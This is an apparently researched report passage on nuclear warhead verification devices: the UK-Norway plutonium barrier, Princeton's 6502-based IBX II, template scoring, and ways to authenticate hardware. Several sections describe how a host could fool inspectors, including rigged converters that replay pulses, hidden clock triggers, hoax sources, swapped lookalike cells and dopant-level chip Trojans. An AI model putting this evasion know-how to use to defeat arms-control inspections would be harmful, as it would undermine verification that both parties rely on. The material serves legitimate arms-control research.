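The fourth step rests on a standard relation. If A is the area of an isotope's peak, meaning the number of gamma rays the detector counted in it, then the ratio of the two amounts is:

N₂₃₉ / N₂₄₀ = (A₂₃₉ / A₂₄₀) × (g₂₄₀ / g₂₃₉) × (ε₂₄₀ / ε₂₃₉)

Here g is the rate at which a fixed amount of the isotope emits gamma rays of that energy, and ε is the fraction of those rays that the detector records. Physicists have measured the values of g, but ε is harder to know because it depends on the container and on how much of the radiation the object itself absorbs.

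Choosing two peaks at nearly the same energy avoids much of this difficulty, because the container then absorbs both kinds of gamma ray almost equally and the last term is close to 1. Plutonium-240, for example, has a peak near 642 keV, and plutonium-239 has one near 646 keV. But peaks this close can overlap, so the answer depends heavily on how well the software fits them. To separate them, a device needs a germanium detector, which must be cooled, and Kütt and Glaser consider the cooling a drawback in the field.

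Other isotopes can also add to a peak. Uranium-237 and americium-241, which both form as plutonium-241 decays, emit some gamma rays of identical energy. In a handbook chapter on measuring plutonium, Sampson plots how the americium's share of several such peaks changes as the material ages. Software that ignored this effect could give different answers for old and new plutonium of the same type.

Mass would be harder to test. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI, 2012) found that gamma rays alone give a good estimate of isotopic ratios but a less precise one of mass, because the thickness of the plutonium shell is uncertain. Adding neutron measurements gives a good estimate of mass, but may also reveal the shell's radius and thickness if the weapon core is a sphere. In 2010 the project hoped to add a mass threshold. The device the two governments described in 2015 still tested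 only for plutonium and its isotopic ratio, so a small piece of weapon-grade plutonium could in principle pass.

### Tests on real plutonium

In autumn 2012, the team used the device at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland to measure plutonium samples of a few hundred grams each, with a range of isotopic ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and, in 2014, tested it on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

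These tests let the team estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory. Every measurement has some uncertainty, so an item whose true ratio is close to the threshold will sometimes fall on the wrong side of it. Laboratory testers can count these mistakes because they know the true ratio. Interpreting a result during an inspection is harder because the inspector sees only the result and cannot tell whether an item that failed was close to the threshold or an obvious fake. Norway and the United Kingdom were still working on this problem in 2015.

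The project published the algorithm on its website, and Norwegian researchers later examined it more closely. Some of them knew the project well; Ole Reistad, for example, had presented its aims in 2009. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019), Reistad, Syed and colleagues used gamma-ray data that the project had collected from plutonium samples during development. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the algorithm fitted peaks. They also concluded that its designers had given too little attention to background radiation, and they analysed how someone could use other radioactive sources to interfere with the result.

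Spent reactor fuel was a harder test because it contains many radioactive substances besides plutonium. A country without nuclear weapons can also study it without learning anyone's weapon secrets. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied the algorithm to gamma-ray data from fuel assemblies with varying amounts of plutonium, then analysed the same data with PC-FRAM, an established program for working out the isotopic composition of nuclear materials.

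The two methods agreed well in the preliminary results. Syed and colleagues attributed the discrepancies to other radioactive nuclei and to the methods' use of different parts of the spectrum. PC-FRAM can use gamma rays over a wide range of energies, so interference in one region need not affect both methods in the same way. The fuel also produced a relatively high background for the peak-fitting method, one of the weaknesses noted in the 2019 study.

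The agreement is encouraging, since an algorithm simple enough for an 8-bit chip gave results close to those of a much more elaborate program. But both methods used the same recorded data, so the comparison could not reveal a fault in the detector. It also did not show how the algorithm would cope with a host who deliberately added radioactive material. Such a host could choose the mixture that would distort the results most, rather than one that occurs by accident, as in spent fuel.

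In *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024) simulated attempts to fool three other information barriers, including TRIS, with hoax objects such as mixtures of gamma-emitting isotopes. They found that many signatures were not unique and might be open to imitation. They did not test the UK-Norway device, whose higher-resolution detector should make some imitations harder. However, this kind of imitation exploits the measurement itself, so it could work even if nobody had tampered with the electronics.

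### The parts that stayed closed

Publishing the algorithm clearly did some good, because researchers could find faults in it and suggest improvements. Kütt and Glaser also praised the documentation, which included the circuit diagrams, a full parts list and the Ada code. An engineer in a third country could use these to build and test the device without help from either government.

The diagrams show how the ATmega2560 connects to the rest of the board, but not the circuits inside it, which its manufacturer keeps private. The internal design of the ATtiny13A, a smaller microcontroller that controls the timing of the analogue circuit, is also private. Kütt and Glaser warn that both chips could be hard to certify and authenticate. The manufacturer of the ATmega2560 had little reason to rig it for warhead inspections. But a host with a state's resources might substitute a lookalike containing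 the kind of "shadow processor" that the Russian weapons scientists feared, so the inspector would need some way to examine the chip itself.

The host's worry is that secret data could stay on these chips after a measurement, even if the published software was supposed to delete it. The chips contain flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

The germanium detector adds to the host's worry because it collects a detailed spectrum even when the test needs less, so the device always holds more secret information than it needs to give a pass or fail result. A template device with a low-resolution detector would hold less.

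Reistad, in *Disarmament Verification*, describes the device's purpose as learning how to build and maintain joint confidence in equipment. Norway and the United Kingdom called the device a research tool that would be challenging to deploy. They had already noticed in 2010 that the system was becoming more complex as they added functions, and they expected that to continue.

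## The Princeton device built on a 1970s processor

While Britain and Norway were refining their microcontroller device, a small group at Princeton University tried to find out how little computing an information barrier needs. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser chose the template method and a sodium iodide detector, as Sandia had for TRIS, because both require little arithmetic. Their first device ran on a fast modern board, and because of its shortcomings they built the second around a chip from 1975.

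### The first prototype

The group built the Information Barrier Experimental, or IBX, in 2015. Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser (2016), in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, explain that they chose the Red Pitaya, a small single-board computer, because its converter samples a voltage 125 million times a second. That is fast enough to trace the outline of a 3-microsecond pulse, so the group could wire the photomultiplier straight to the board without the usual amplifiers and filters. A second, two-layer board supplied the high voltage and ran the buttons and lamps. The parts cost about $700, and the group published the software and the design of the second board.

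In a test, a cobalt-60 source represented the genuine warhead. The same source with some caesium-137 nearby, which added about 7 percent to the count rate, represented the fake. The software turned each spectrum into a running total from low energy to high and found the largest gap between the item's curve and the template's. Over 50 one-minute measurements of each item, the gap averaged 0.004 for the genuine warhead and 0.016 for the fake, so a threshold of 0.010 separated them reliably.

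The measurements were good, but an inspector would have had trouble trusting the board. The Red Pitaya's makers had promised "open instruments for everyone" when raising money for it, but they did not publish the whole design. Its main chip combined an 866 MHz processor with an FPGA, both proprietary, and the board ran Linux. IBX had few parts, but one of them was a complete modern computer. The prototype also saved the size of every pulse on a removable memory card, which helped with debugging, but no host could allow such recording near a warhead.

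Kütt and colleagues called the Red Pitaya an interim solution. *Information barrier experimental* (2018), the journal paper on the device, presents IBX as the first platform designed to help a broad research community study the vulnerabilities of such equipment. The team did not intend it for real inspections.

### A processor that outsiders have mapped

Kütt and Glaser used the MOS 6502 in their second device, IBX II. This processor ran early home computers, game consoles and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, including 1,019 that serve only as resistors, though in earlier talks they gave a total of about 3,500. The AMD 586 in Sandia's NG-TRIS has roughly a thousand times as many transistors. The 6502 handles 8 bits at a time, has 56 instructions and runs at about 1 MHz.

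The original design drawings are not available, so knowledge of the chip comes from taking it apart. According to Archaeology magazine's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor*, three enthusiasts photographed its layers at high resolution and mapped the circuitry. Their website, Visual 6502, simulates the chip at work. Another project used their circuit diagram to build the Monster 6502, a working copy made of separate transistors at a scale of 7,000 to 1. Others have written programs that imitate the 6502 instruction by instruction, or have reproduced its circuits on FPGAs. Kütt and Glaser think the 6502 may be the best understood microprocessor at the transistor level.

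Kütt and Glaser used the processor inside an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with eight slots for extra circuit boards, which made it easy to connect a radiation detector. According to Kütt and Glaser (2018), in *Retrocomputer für Abrüstungsverifikation und eine kernwaffenfreie Welt*, Steve Jobs had wanted only two slots, but his co-founder Steve Wozniak insisted on eight. Kütt and Glaser designed two boards for the slots and published the diagrams and the program. They also published a modified Apple II emulator that simulates both boards, so anyone can run the program on a modern computer. Princeton Engineering puts the cost of the device at about $250.

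### From a pulse to a spectrum

One card supplies the photomultiplier with about 1,000 volts. The other turns each pulse into a number.

The sodium iodide crystal gives off about 38,000 photons for every 1,000 keV that a gamma ray deposits in it. Amplifiers on the second card turn the photomultiplier's output into a voltage pulse, and filters smooth it. A 3,000 keV ray produces a pulse of about 10 volts. The converter needs 10 to 15 microseconds to measure a voltage, longer than the pulse stays at its peak, so a peak-and-hold circuit holds the peak voltage steady until the converter has finished.

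The converter produces a 12-bit number, but the 6502 reads only the top 8 bits. This leaves 256 values, called channels, each about 12 keV wide. The program adds one to the count for the matching channel and resets the circuit for the next pulse. Each count is stored in two bytes, so the whole spectrum takes 512 bytes of memory.

The device also has to match each channel to an energy. Like TRIS, it has welding rods containing thorium around the crystal, and these produce a peak at 2,614 keV. The program finds the centre of the peak by searching for a window whose middle channel is also the average channel of the counts in it. It then rescales the spectrum so that the peak falls in channel 226, using only whole-number multiplication and division. A table, made once when the device is new, corrects for a detector response that is not quite proportional to energy. Small calibration errors matter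 little as long as the results are repeatable, because the template and the inspected item go through the same process.

A measurement ends after 262,144 events, which is 2 to the power of 18. Kütt and Glaser expect about 2,000 events a second from a warhead a metre away, so the measurement takes:

262,144 / 2,000 ≈ 131 seconds

The slow processor does have a cost. Handling one event takes about 50 microseconds, and during that time another gamma ray may arrive, a problem known as pile-up. At 2,000 events a second, the average number of arrivals in 50 microseconds is 2,000 × 0.00005 = 0.1. Because the rays arrive at random, the chance of at least one is:

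1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

Pile-up therefore affects about 9.5 percent of events in IBX II. At the same rate, it would have affected about 0.6 percent in IBX, whose pulses last 3 microseconds. IBX could also discard most overlapping pulses by comparing their area with their height, whereas IBX II records only the height. At 10,000 events a second, pile-up would affect 39 percent of events in IBX II, so an inspector could not speed up the measurement much by moving the detector closer.

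### Comparing twelve numbers

Before comparing two spectra, the program merges the 256 channels into twelve broad bins. In the version that Glaser and colleagues describe, each bin is 250 keV wide. An average channel holds only about 1,000 counts, and chance alone makes such a number vary by about 3 percent. An average bin holds about 22,000, which varies by less than 1 percent. The program then calculates:

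χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of counts in bin i for the inspected item, Tᵢ is the number in the template, and the sum runs over all twelve bins. Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in one bin and the inspected item has 10,400. That bin adds 400² / 10,000 = 16 to the sum. A genuine item would also differ slightly from the template, because radioactive decay is random. With 10,000 expected counts, the typical difference is the square root of 10,000, or 100, so chance alone adds about 100² / 10,000 = 1.

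A genuine item should score about 11 across the twelve bins. The expected score is one less than the number of bins because the total count is fixed, so the other eleven bins determine the last. Glaser and colleagues calculate that a genuine item would score above 30 by chance about once in 1,000 inspections.

Unlike the TRIS formula, this one allows only for chance, not for harmless differences between warheads of the same type. Kütt and Glaser leave it to negotiators to change the widths and weights of the bins, or to set a threshold high enough to accept warheads of different ages.

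Because the measurement stops at a fixed total of 262,144 events, two items with the same shape of spectrum can score the same even if one is much less radioactive. The weaker item just takes longer to reach the total. The welding rods provide a partial check. They emit gamma rays at a constant rate, so during a longer measurement they would contribute a larger share of the counts, and the bin containing the thorium peak would have too many counts. The inspector might also notice the longer wait, but Glaser and colleagues suggest withholding the result until an agreed time has passed so that the inspector doesn't learn the true duration.

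### The cobalt and caesium test

Kütt and Glaser tested IBX II in much the same way as IBX. The genuine item consisted of two small cobalt-60 sources 35 millimetres from the crystal. To make the invalid item, they added a caesium-137 source 140 millimetres away. They measured each item 150 times and set the threshold at 100, a number they describe as arbitrary. The two items' scores were clearly separate.

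The program took up about 4,000 bytes and needed less than 1,500 bytes of working memory. Someone who knows the 6502's language could read all of it, unlike the contents of the 400-megabyte disc in the American NG-AMS. The spectra were about as sharp as those from a modern commercial instrument connected to the same kind of detector, because the detector's crystal blurs the energies so much that better electronics would hardly help.

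The test is good evidence that a 1 MHz processor can do the job, but weaker evidence of how well the device would catch a fake. With a threshold of 100, one bin of 10,000 counts could be off by nearly 10 percent and still pass if the other bins matched closely. The template was the average of 150 runs on the genuine item, apparently the same runs that Kütt and Glaser scored against it. If so, the test could not show whether a template would still fit after the equipment had spent months in storage.

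The items were weak laboratory sources, with none of the plutonium, uranium or heavy casing of a warhead. Nobody tried to cheat by designing a source to match the template or by altering the device. The prototype showed its results on a monitor and could save spectra to a floppy disk. For inspections, Kütt and Glaser planned a mode that shows only a green or red light.

### Plutonium and imitations

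The twelve-bin comparison has since worked on real plutonium. In 2017, members of the group measured a solid 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball at the Device Assembly Facility, an American nuclear weapons site. Glaser and colleagues compared 100 measurements of the ball with its template, and all scored well below 30. They do not say that IBX II took the data. They scaled the counts down to 262,144 and refer readers to the paper on the original IBX for the equipment, so the result supports the mathematics more than the old hardware. They report no similar test with a fake.

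*Punched-Out!!* (Barak, Glaser and colleagues, 2018) lists the counts in all twelve bins for the ball, which show where the test is sensitive. The first two bins hold 110,029 and 88,437 counts, about three quarters of the total, and the last holds 333. A 4 percent excess in the second bin would add about 141 to the score, enough to fail the item on its own even with a threshold of 100. The same excess in the last bin would add about 0.5, less than chance variation does. A cheat would therefore have to match the spectrum closely at low energies but not at the highest ones.

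Kütt later helped test his own designs against such a cheat. He and Fichtlscherer simulated hoaxes against IBX and IBX II as well as TRIS, including a warhead made with reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapon-grade. In the simulations, devices with few bins also had trouble with warheads of different ages. The threshold is therefore hard to set, because raising it to accept an old but genuine warhead could also let a hoax pass.

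*Mimicking Nuclear Warhead Signatures via Shielding of Radioactive Material* (Lucke, Fichtlscherer and Kütt, 2026) examines hoaxes that use shielding to make the radiation from other sources resemble a warhead's. It describes the uniqueness of warhead signatures as a continuing challenge.

### The argument from age

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting old chips. The first is that they are thousands or even millions of times less capable than modern ones, which leaves little room for hidden functions. The second is that a manufacturer forty years ago could not have planned for this use. To rig IBX II at the factory, someone would have had to plant a flaw in the 6502 that has remained undiscovered and would defeat a program written decades later.

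The second reason is stronger. The designer of a hidden function has to know what it should change, and someone designing the 6502 in the 1970s could not have known where a program written decades later would store its score or what would count as a pass.

Limited computing power is less reassuring, because a hidden switch can be very simple, like the clock-triggered one that Vavrek and colleagues describe. A 1 MHz processor can easily run the handful of instructions needed to replace a "fail" with a "pass". The program's small size helps more than the chip's slowness, because an inspector can read 4,000 bytes and account for every one.

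Both reasons also depend on the chip being what it appears to be. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that these processors are so simple that building in a backdoor would be practically impossible. That may be true of the original design, but a host could make a new chip with a different design that behaves like a 6502 and print an old date on it.

A genuine 6502 need not be old, because Western Design Center still makes them. The company estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. When Kütt and Glaser presented the project at a hacker conference in Leipzig in 2017, they showed five examples from three manufacturers, dated from 1978 to 2012. The argument from age applies to the 1978 chip but not to the 2012 one, because the makers of the newer chip could have known about information barriers.

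The electronics website Hackaday covered the talk, and a reader there objected that modern factories could hide an advanced processor and extra memory inside an old chip design, where an X-ray might miss them. Rough arithmetic supports this. The 6502's features are about 8 micrometres across, about 600 times larger than those of the 14-nanometre chips current at the time of the talk. At that ratio, a complete copy of the 6502 would shrink from about 4 millimetres across to about 7 micrometres, which is smaller than one feature of the original.

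The same reader suggested loading a trusted processor design onto an FPGA instead. The inspector would then have to trust the FPGA, a large proprietary chip of the kind that had made IBX hard to authenticate.

Kütt and Glaser had expected the question of genuineness. In the Leipzig talk they listed four possible ways to settle it, and thought that only one had to work:

- X-ray microscopy could show whether the circuit matches the known one.
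- Forensic tests could date the chip or its package.
- Records could show where the chip had been.
- Electrical tests could check that it behaves like a 6502.

They may have been too optimistic about some of these checks. The Monster 6502 is built from thousands of separate transistors but behaves like the original processor, so correct behaviour is weak evidence of what is inside a package. It also cannot rule out a function that waits for a trigger. Dating the package would not establish the chip's age, because a host could put a new chip in an old package. In 2019, Kütt and Glaser still described X-ray comparison and proof of age as future work.

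Buying the parts differently might help more. Because 6502s are common, Kütt and Glaser suggested that the inspector could supply the hardware or both sides could acquire it together. If the two sides picked chips at random from old stock around the world, the host would have to tamper with a great many in advance. The host could still swap a chip later if it were alone with the device before the inspection. Kütt and Glaser mentioned tamper-indicating features as a possible remedy, along with an enclosure to block radio signals.

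### The parts around the processor

The figure of 4,237 transistors covers only the processor. The Apple IIe also came with 64 kilobytes of memory. Memory of that type needs at least one transistor for each bit, so the memory chips contain more than half a million transistors. Their circuits are very repetitive, which should make them easier to inspect than a processor with the same number of transistors. But an inspector still has to check them, along with the permanent memory that holds Apple's built-in software.

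The two cards add more chips. The data card uses amplifiers, simple logic chips and an AD1674 converter, and Hackaday remarked that nearly everything on it could have come from a 1980s shop. The high-voltage card uses a compact commercial module. Kütt and Glaser chose the module mainly for safety, and they say replacing it with separate parts would be straightforward.

The converter is more worrying because it handles every pulse before the 6502 does. A rigged converter could record the pulse heights from the trusted reference item and replay them when the host presented a fake. The 6502 would then compare the false data correctly and report a match. The simple barrier chip in the American NG-AMS had the same weakness. Using old parts protects against such tampering only if the converter is old too. Kütt and Glaser hoped to use X-ray microscopy on other components as well as the processor,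 but they did not propose a simpler converter.

They planned to replace the Apple IIe, which they admitted was fairly complex, with a purpose-built device that would need only a 6502, the circuits from the two cards, and enough memory for the program and the template. They also considered replacing some of the electronic memory with punched cards, an idea they later developed for storing templates. In *Hardware Security at the Limit*, Glaser (2018) invited computer security researchers to help with the remaining problems and challenged anyone who doubted the device by asking, "Can you make it even simpler, or can you defeat it?"

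In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue that vintage computers make authentication easier, but that the inspector still has to check the stored program. They tried to simplify the electronics with a device that has no program. It uses about 500 separate components, such as resistors and individual transistors, and counts only the neutrons that pass through an item and arrive within agreed windows of time. The raw detector signal passes through just 15 of these components. In a test with a hidden sheet of uranium in the beam to mask the item's composition, the device clearly distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

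The device is less flexible than IBX II, because changing what it measures means adjusting or rebuilding the circuit, while IBX II needs only new software. Kowitt and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could substitute a rigged component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply or the cables.

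## How each party checks that the built device matches its design

The Princeton group and the UK-Norway project published their circuit diagrams and programs, but the unit placed next to the warhead may contain a different chip, an extra wire or an altered program. An inspector can check for such differences in several ways. More thorough checks take longer and cost more, and the most thorough destroy the unit.

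The host faces the same problem with any part it did not make, but it can also shield the room and keep the device afterwards, so a hidden transmitter could not send information out. These measures do not protect the inspector against a hidden switch, which would operate inside the room, so the inspector depends far more on examining the device itself.

### Functional tests

The least thorough check is to measure something both sides already know and see whether the right lamp lights. This doesn't damage the device, and it catches broken parts, poor calibration and crude frauds, such as a lamp wired to a battery, which would show green even for an empty box.

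A lamp that someone secretly controls is harder to detect. If the inspector could present ten samples, each equally likely to be genuine or fake, in containers that the host could not tell apart, a host who guessed every time would have a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of getting all ten right. But if the host knows which sample is which, the test proves almost nothing. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron pointed out that the samples would have to contain kilograms of plutonium or uranium and stay in the host's facility. They found it hard to imagine how an inspector could put one in the device without the host knowing which it was. They suggested using a generator that imitates the detector's pulses, which would test everything except the detector. In 2012 they knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a host might allow on site.

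Under New START, inspectors did little more than check that their neutron counters registered a higher rate near a calibration source. According to Vavrek and colleagues, the procedure included little or no testing for tampering with the software in the counter's microcontroller. That may have been acceptable for a neutron counter, but a device that verifies warheads would need more thorough checks.

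Even that modest standard lapsed when New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

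### Testing with random settings

A more searching kind of functional test comes from software engineering. In fuzz testing, programmers feed a program random inputs to see whether it crashes. In differential fuzz testing, they give two versions of a program the same random inputs and compare the outputs. Vavrek and colleagues adapted the method in 2024 to find tampering in a radiation detector that the inspector supplies. It works like this:

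1. Before handing the device over, the inspector measures a known source many times under randomly chosen settings and records each spectrum. The list of settings stays secret.
2. The host takes the device away for certification and may tamper with it.
3. The two sides use the device in the inspection.
4. The host returns it immediately, which leaves no time to undo any tampering.
5. The inspector repeats the measurements with the same settings and compares the new spectra with the old ones.

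The settings can include the device's clock. A hidden switch set to trigger at the hour of the inspection will then also trigger when the inspector sets the clock to that hour with an ordinary source in front of the detector.

To allow for the randomness of radioactive decay, the team scored each pair of spectra as follows:

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

Here pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in channel j before and after the handover, and J is the number of channels, 1,024 in this case. If the counts differ only by chance, the score is near 1. A channel with 1,000 counts before and 1,100 after would add 100² / 2,100, or about 4.8, to the sum.

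The detector was a sodium iodide crystal four inches on each side, and the known source was caesium-137. The team rigged the device by replacing functions in a software library that the measuring program called, without changing the program. In the first attack, the altered library duplicated about 10 percent of the gamma rays whenever the clock read between 2 and 3 pm. The team made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, with the clock set at random between 1 and 4 pm. Every score on the clean device stayed below the alarm level of 2, while 38 scores on the rigged device exceeded it, close to the third expected when the attack is active for one hour out of three.

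The second attack, which did not use the clock, compared the total count with an expected value and added or dropped counts to bring the total closer to it. Changing the detector's gain and pulse width altered the total, which triggered the hidden code to adjust it, and 70 of the 100 scores exceeded the alarm level. However, the team had to raise that level to 4 because the clean detector had drifted more between runs, and one clean measurement still set off a false alarm.

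These results show that the method can work, but the test conditions favoured the inspector. The random clock settings covered only three hours, including the hour of the attack. If an inspector spread 100 settings over a whole year, the chance of hitting one particular hour would be about 100 / 8,760, or 1.1 percent. Knowing the inspection schedule would help with a clock trigger, but not with a trigger that depends on something the inspector never thinks to vary. Vavrek and colleagues give the example of code that acts only when it recognises plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. Tests with caesium would never set it off, so the inspector might need samples of plutonium or weapons-grade uranium.

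Temperature is another difficulty because it changes the photomultiplier's response. The team ran both sets of measurements in one place within a few hours, but a real instrument might be moved between countries and sit for weeks.

Fuzz testing is also poorly suited to information barriers because it compares whole spectra, while a barrier releases only about one to six bits. Devices like TRIS deliberately give the user few settings to change, and the host may refuse to return a device that has measured a warhead. Fuzz testing looks more useful for equipment that handles no secrets, such as the instruments that international inspectors leave in locked cabinets at civilian nuclear plants. Vavrek and colleagues also suggest this use.

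### Comparing code and memory

An inspector can also read out the device's memory and compare it with a reference copy made from the agreed source code. This leaves the device intact and exposes any changed byte in the memory that the inspector reads, but it misses changes elsewhere. For example, it would miss the altered library in the fuzzing experiment if the inspector read only the measuring program.

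An inspector can remove the memory chip and read it on separate equipment instead of relying on a fingerprint that the suspect machine calculates itself, as with TRIS. This is harder if the processor has built-in memory.

The reference copy may itself be compromised. Vavrek and colleagues mention the "Trusting Trust" attack, in which a rigged compiler inserts a hidden function into a program whose source code is clean. They want the inspector to have the source code, the finished program and the compiler, but even then they regard the check as necessary but not sufficient.

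FPGAs need a similar check of the bitstream, the data file that configures them. Many FPGAs load it from a separate memory chip each time the power comes on, so an inspector can copy it from that chip or record it as it loads. Comparing two bitstreams is easy, but working out what an unfamiliar one does is much harder because manufacturers usually keep the format secret. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. Several of the FPGA studies reported complete success, but their methods had been tested only on very small designs. The review found no publicly available, peer-reviewed tool that could turn any bitstream back into a circuit.

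### Looking at boards and through packages

The inspector can start checking the circuit boards with the parts list and a magnifying glass, which are enough to follow every copper track on a two-layer board. Without disabling the unit, X-rays can show the tracks buried in thicker boards and the outline of the silicon inside a chip's plastic package. They could therefore expose a second piece of silicon in a package, or the disguised memory chips that worried the Russian reviewers of CIVET.

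An ordinary X-ray image is too coarse to show individual transistors, so a chip with the right outline and the wrong circuit would pass this check. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that detailed X-ray imaging of chips has so far needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense beams. Infrared light can also image a chip without destroying it, but with limited resolution. To see a modern chip's transistors, an inspector usually still has to take the chip apart.

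### Taking a chip apart

Karadağ and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A technician dissolves the chip's plastic package with acid and often cuts one sample in half to measure the thickness of its layers. On another sample, the technician removes the layers one at a time with chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions, and photographs each with a scanning electron microscope. Each picture covers only a tiny area, so one layer may require thousands. Software joins the pictures, lines up the layers and traces the wires and transistors to produce a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.

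If the design is unknown, analysts must then work out what the gates do together. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how this work has moved from manual analysis towards graph theory and machine learning. An inspector who already has the agreed design can skip this step and look for places where the pictures differ from it.

Either way, the chip is ruined, so the inspector cannot use it afterwards to measure a warhead. A slip can also ruin a chip before the technician has finished, so perfect results require several samples of the same chip, as Karadağ and colleagues note.

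### Ten units, one of them for the warhead

Random selection lets the inspector examine copies of the device instead of the one used for the measurement. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues describe the procedure in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*. The host presents several supposedly identical units, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes one or more of the others home to examine. The host can certify every unit beforehand, so it can accept whichever one the inspector picks. The units taken home hold no secrets because they have never measured a secret item.

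Suppose the host supplies ten units, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and dismantles the other nine. If the host has rigged one unit, it goes undetected only if the inspector picks it for the measurement, a 1 in 10 chance. If the host has rigged two or more, at least one will be among the nine dismantled, so the inspector always finds out. A host that rigged one unit in each of three inspections would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection in all three.

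All of this assumes that dismantling a rigged unit always reveals the tampering. Suppose instead that it does so with probability d, independently for each unit. If the host rigs r units, the chance that a rigged unit measures the warhead and the inspector finds nothing is:

P = (r / 10) × (1 − d)^(r − 1)

The first factor is the chance that the inspector picks a rigged unit for the measurement. The second is the chance that the remaining r − 1 rigged units all survive examination. A host that knows d will choose whatever r makes P largest:

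| Chance that dismantling exposes a rigged unit | Host's best number to rig | Chance of cheating undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 or 2 | 10% |
| 20% | 4 or 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 39% |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |

The scheme tolerates some mistakes, because an examination that works only half the time gives the host no better odds than a perfect one. But if the host knows of an alteration that the inspector's equipment cannot detect, it can put that alteration in all ten units and be certain of success, no matter how many are dismantled.

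MacArthur and colleagues also say that random selection is not authentication by itself. It moves the examination to a laboratory where the inspector has time and privacy. They stress that the units must stay identical after the choice. The inspector must track the chosen unit inside the host's facility until the measurement, and the others on the way home. Otherwise the host could swap the chosen unit for a rigged one after the inspector has left with nine clean ones.

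Their paper challenges the case for simplicity by arguing that size now matters more than complexity, because an inspector can take even a complicated part home and examine it thoroughly. They therefore prefer devices made of small modules, though not so small that people lose track of them. Small modules also cost less to duplicate, which matters because reducing the 1-in-10 chance to 1 in 100 would take 100 copies. The argument is persuasive for detectors and power supplies. For chips, it depends on how well the laboratory can examine them, and even a laboratory can fail to examine a complicated chip thoroughly.

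An inspector who finds tampering may have trouble proving it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on checking security chips, considers what happens when the examination destroys the evidence. (A hardware Trojan is a malicious alteration to a chip.) The host could then claim that the inspector made the accusation up. The participants had no complete answer, but they suggested dismantling the chips in public, the way officials recount votes. They also proposed planting deliberately altered chips among the samples to catch examiners who report "clean" without looking.

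### What the microscope can miss

The best public evidence on how well dismantling works comes from a team at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. They had design files and finished chips for four manufacturing processes, with smallest features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They could not alter the finished chips, so a colleague made 40 small changes to the design files, and the others searched for mismatches without knowing where to look. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that they found 37. All three misses were at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dust can cover a row of cells, the small ready-made circuits that perform logic operations. The search also produced about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

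Finding 37 of the 40 changes would be ample for random selection if the misses were accidents. Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, re-examined its images to find out whether better pictures would help. Their improved method, which compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell, found all 40 changes. But in every process they also found cells that look almost or exactly alike but do different jobs. At 28 nanometres, their measure could not distinguish the cells in five pairs. Most such pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

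To show why this matters, the team altered the design of Ibex, an openly published processor core. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. The team simulated the altered design but did not manufacture it.

That alteration is always on, so a program that tried something forbidden would reveal it. According to Dorschel and colleagues, a hidden switch that waits for a trigger would require many more swapped cells. Functional tests and imaging therefore support each other to some extent, because the alterations that are hardest to see in images may be easier to expose with tests.

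Designers can also avoid the lookalike cells, so that anyone who swaps one in will leave a visible difference. Excluding the nine lookalike cell types at 28 nanometres made the test design only 0.013 percent larger and 0.047 percent slower.

This defence works against someone who swaps one standard cell for another, perhaps by tampering with the files on their way to the factory. Dorschel and colleagues limited their study to that kind of attack and think no practical defence exists against an attacker with unrestricted control of manufacturing. A host with a state's resources might come close to that level of control.

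For example, it could alter the dopants, which are small amounts of elements such as boron or phosphorus that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the dopant in part of a transistor can leave the transistor permanently on or off, while every shape and wire still matches the design. Ordinary electron microscope images may not show the change. Some methods can make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of them across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. An inspector without these methods would be in the bottom row of the table, at least for this kind of tampering.

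Newer chips are even harder to check. Karadağ and colleagues found that most published work on taking chips apart concerns processes from 180 to 28 nanometres, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers dealt with the three-dimensional transistors used at 22 nanometres and below, and they conclude that nobody can properly verify chips made with current processes, including the chips in leading AI systems. Laboratories that don't publish may do better, but a government that relied on them would be using methods the other side cannot check. The published work is also hard to confirm, since the reviewers could reproduce key results from only seven of the 187 papers.

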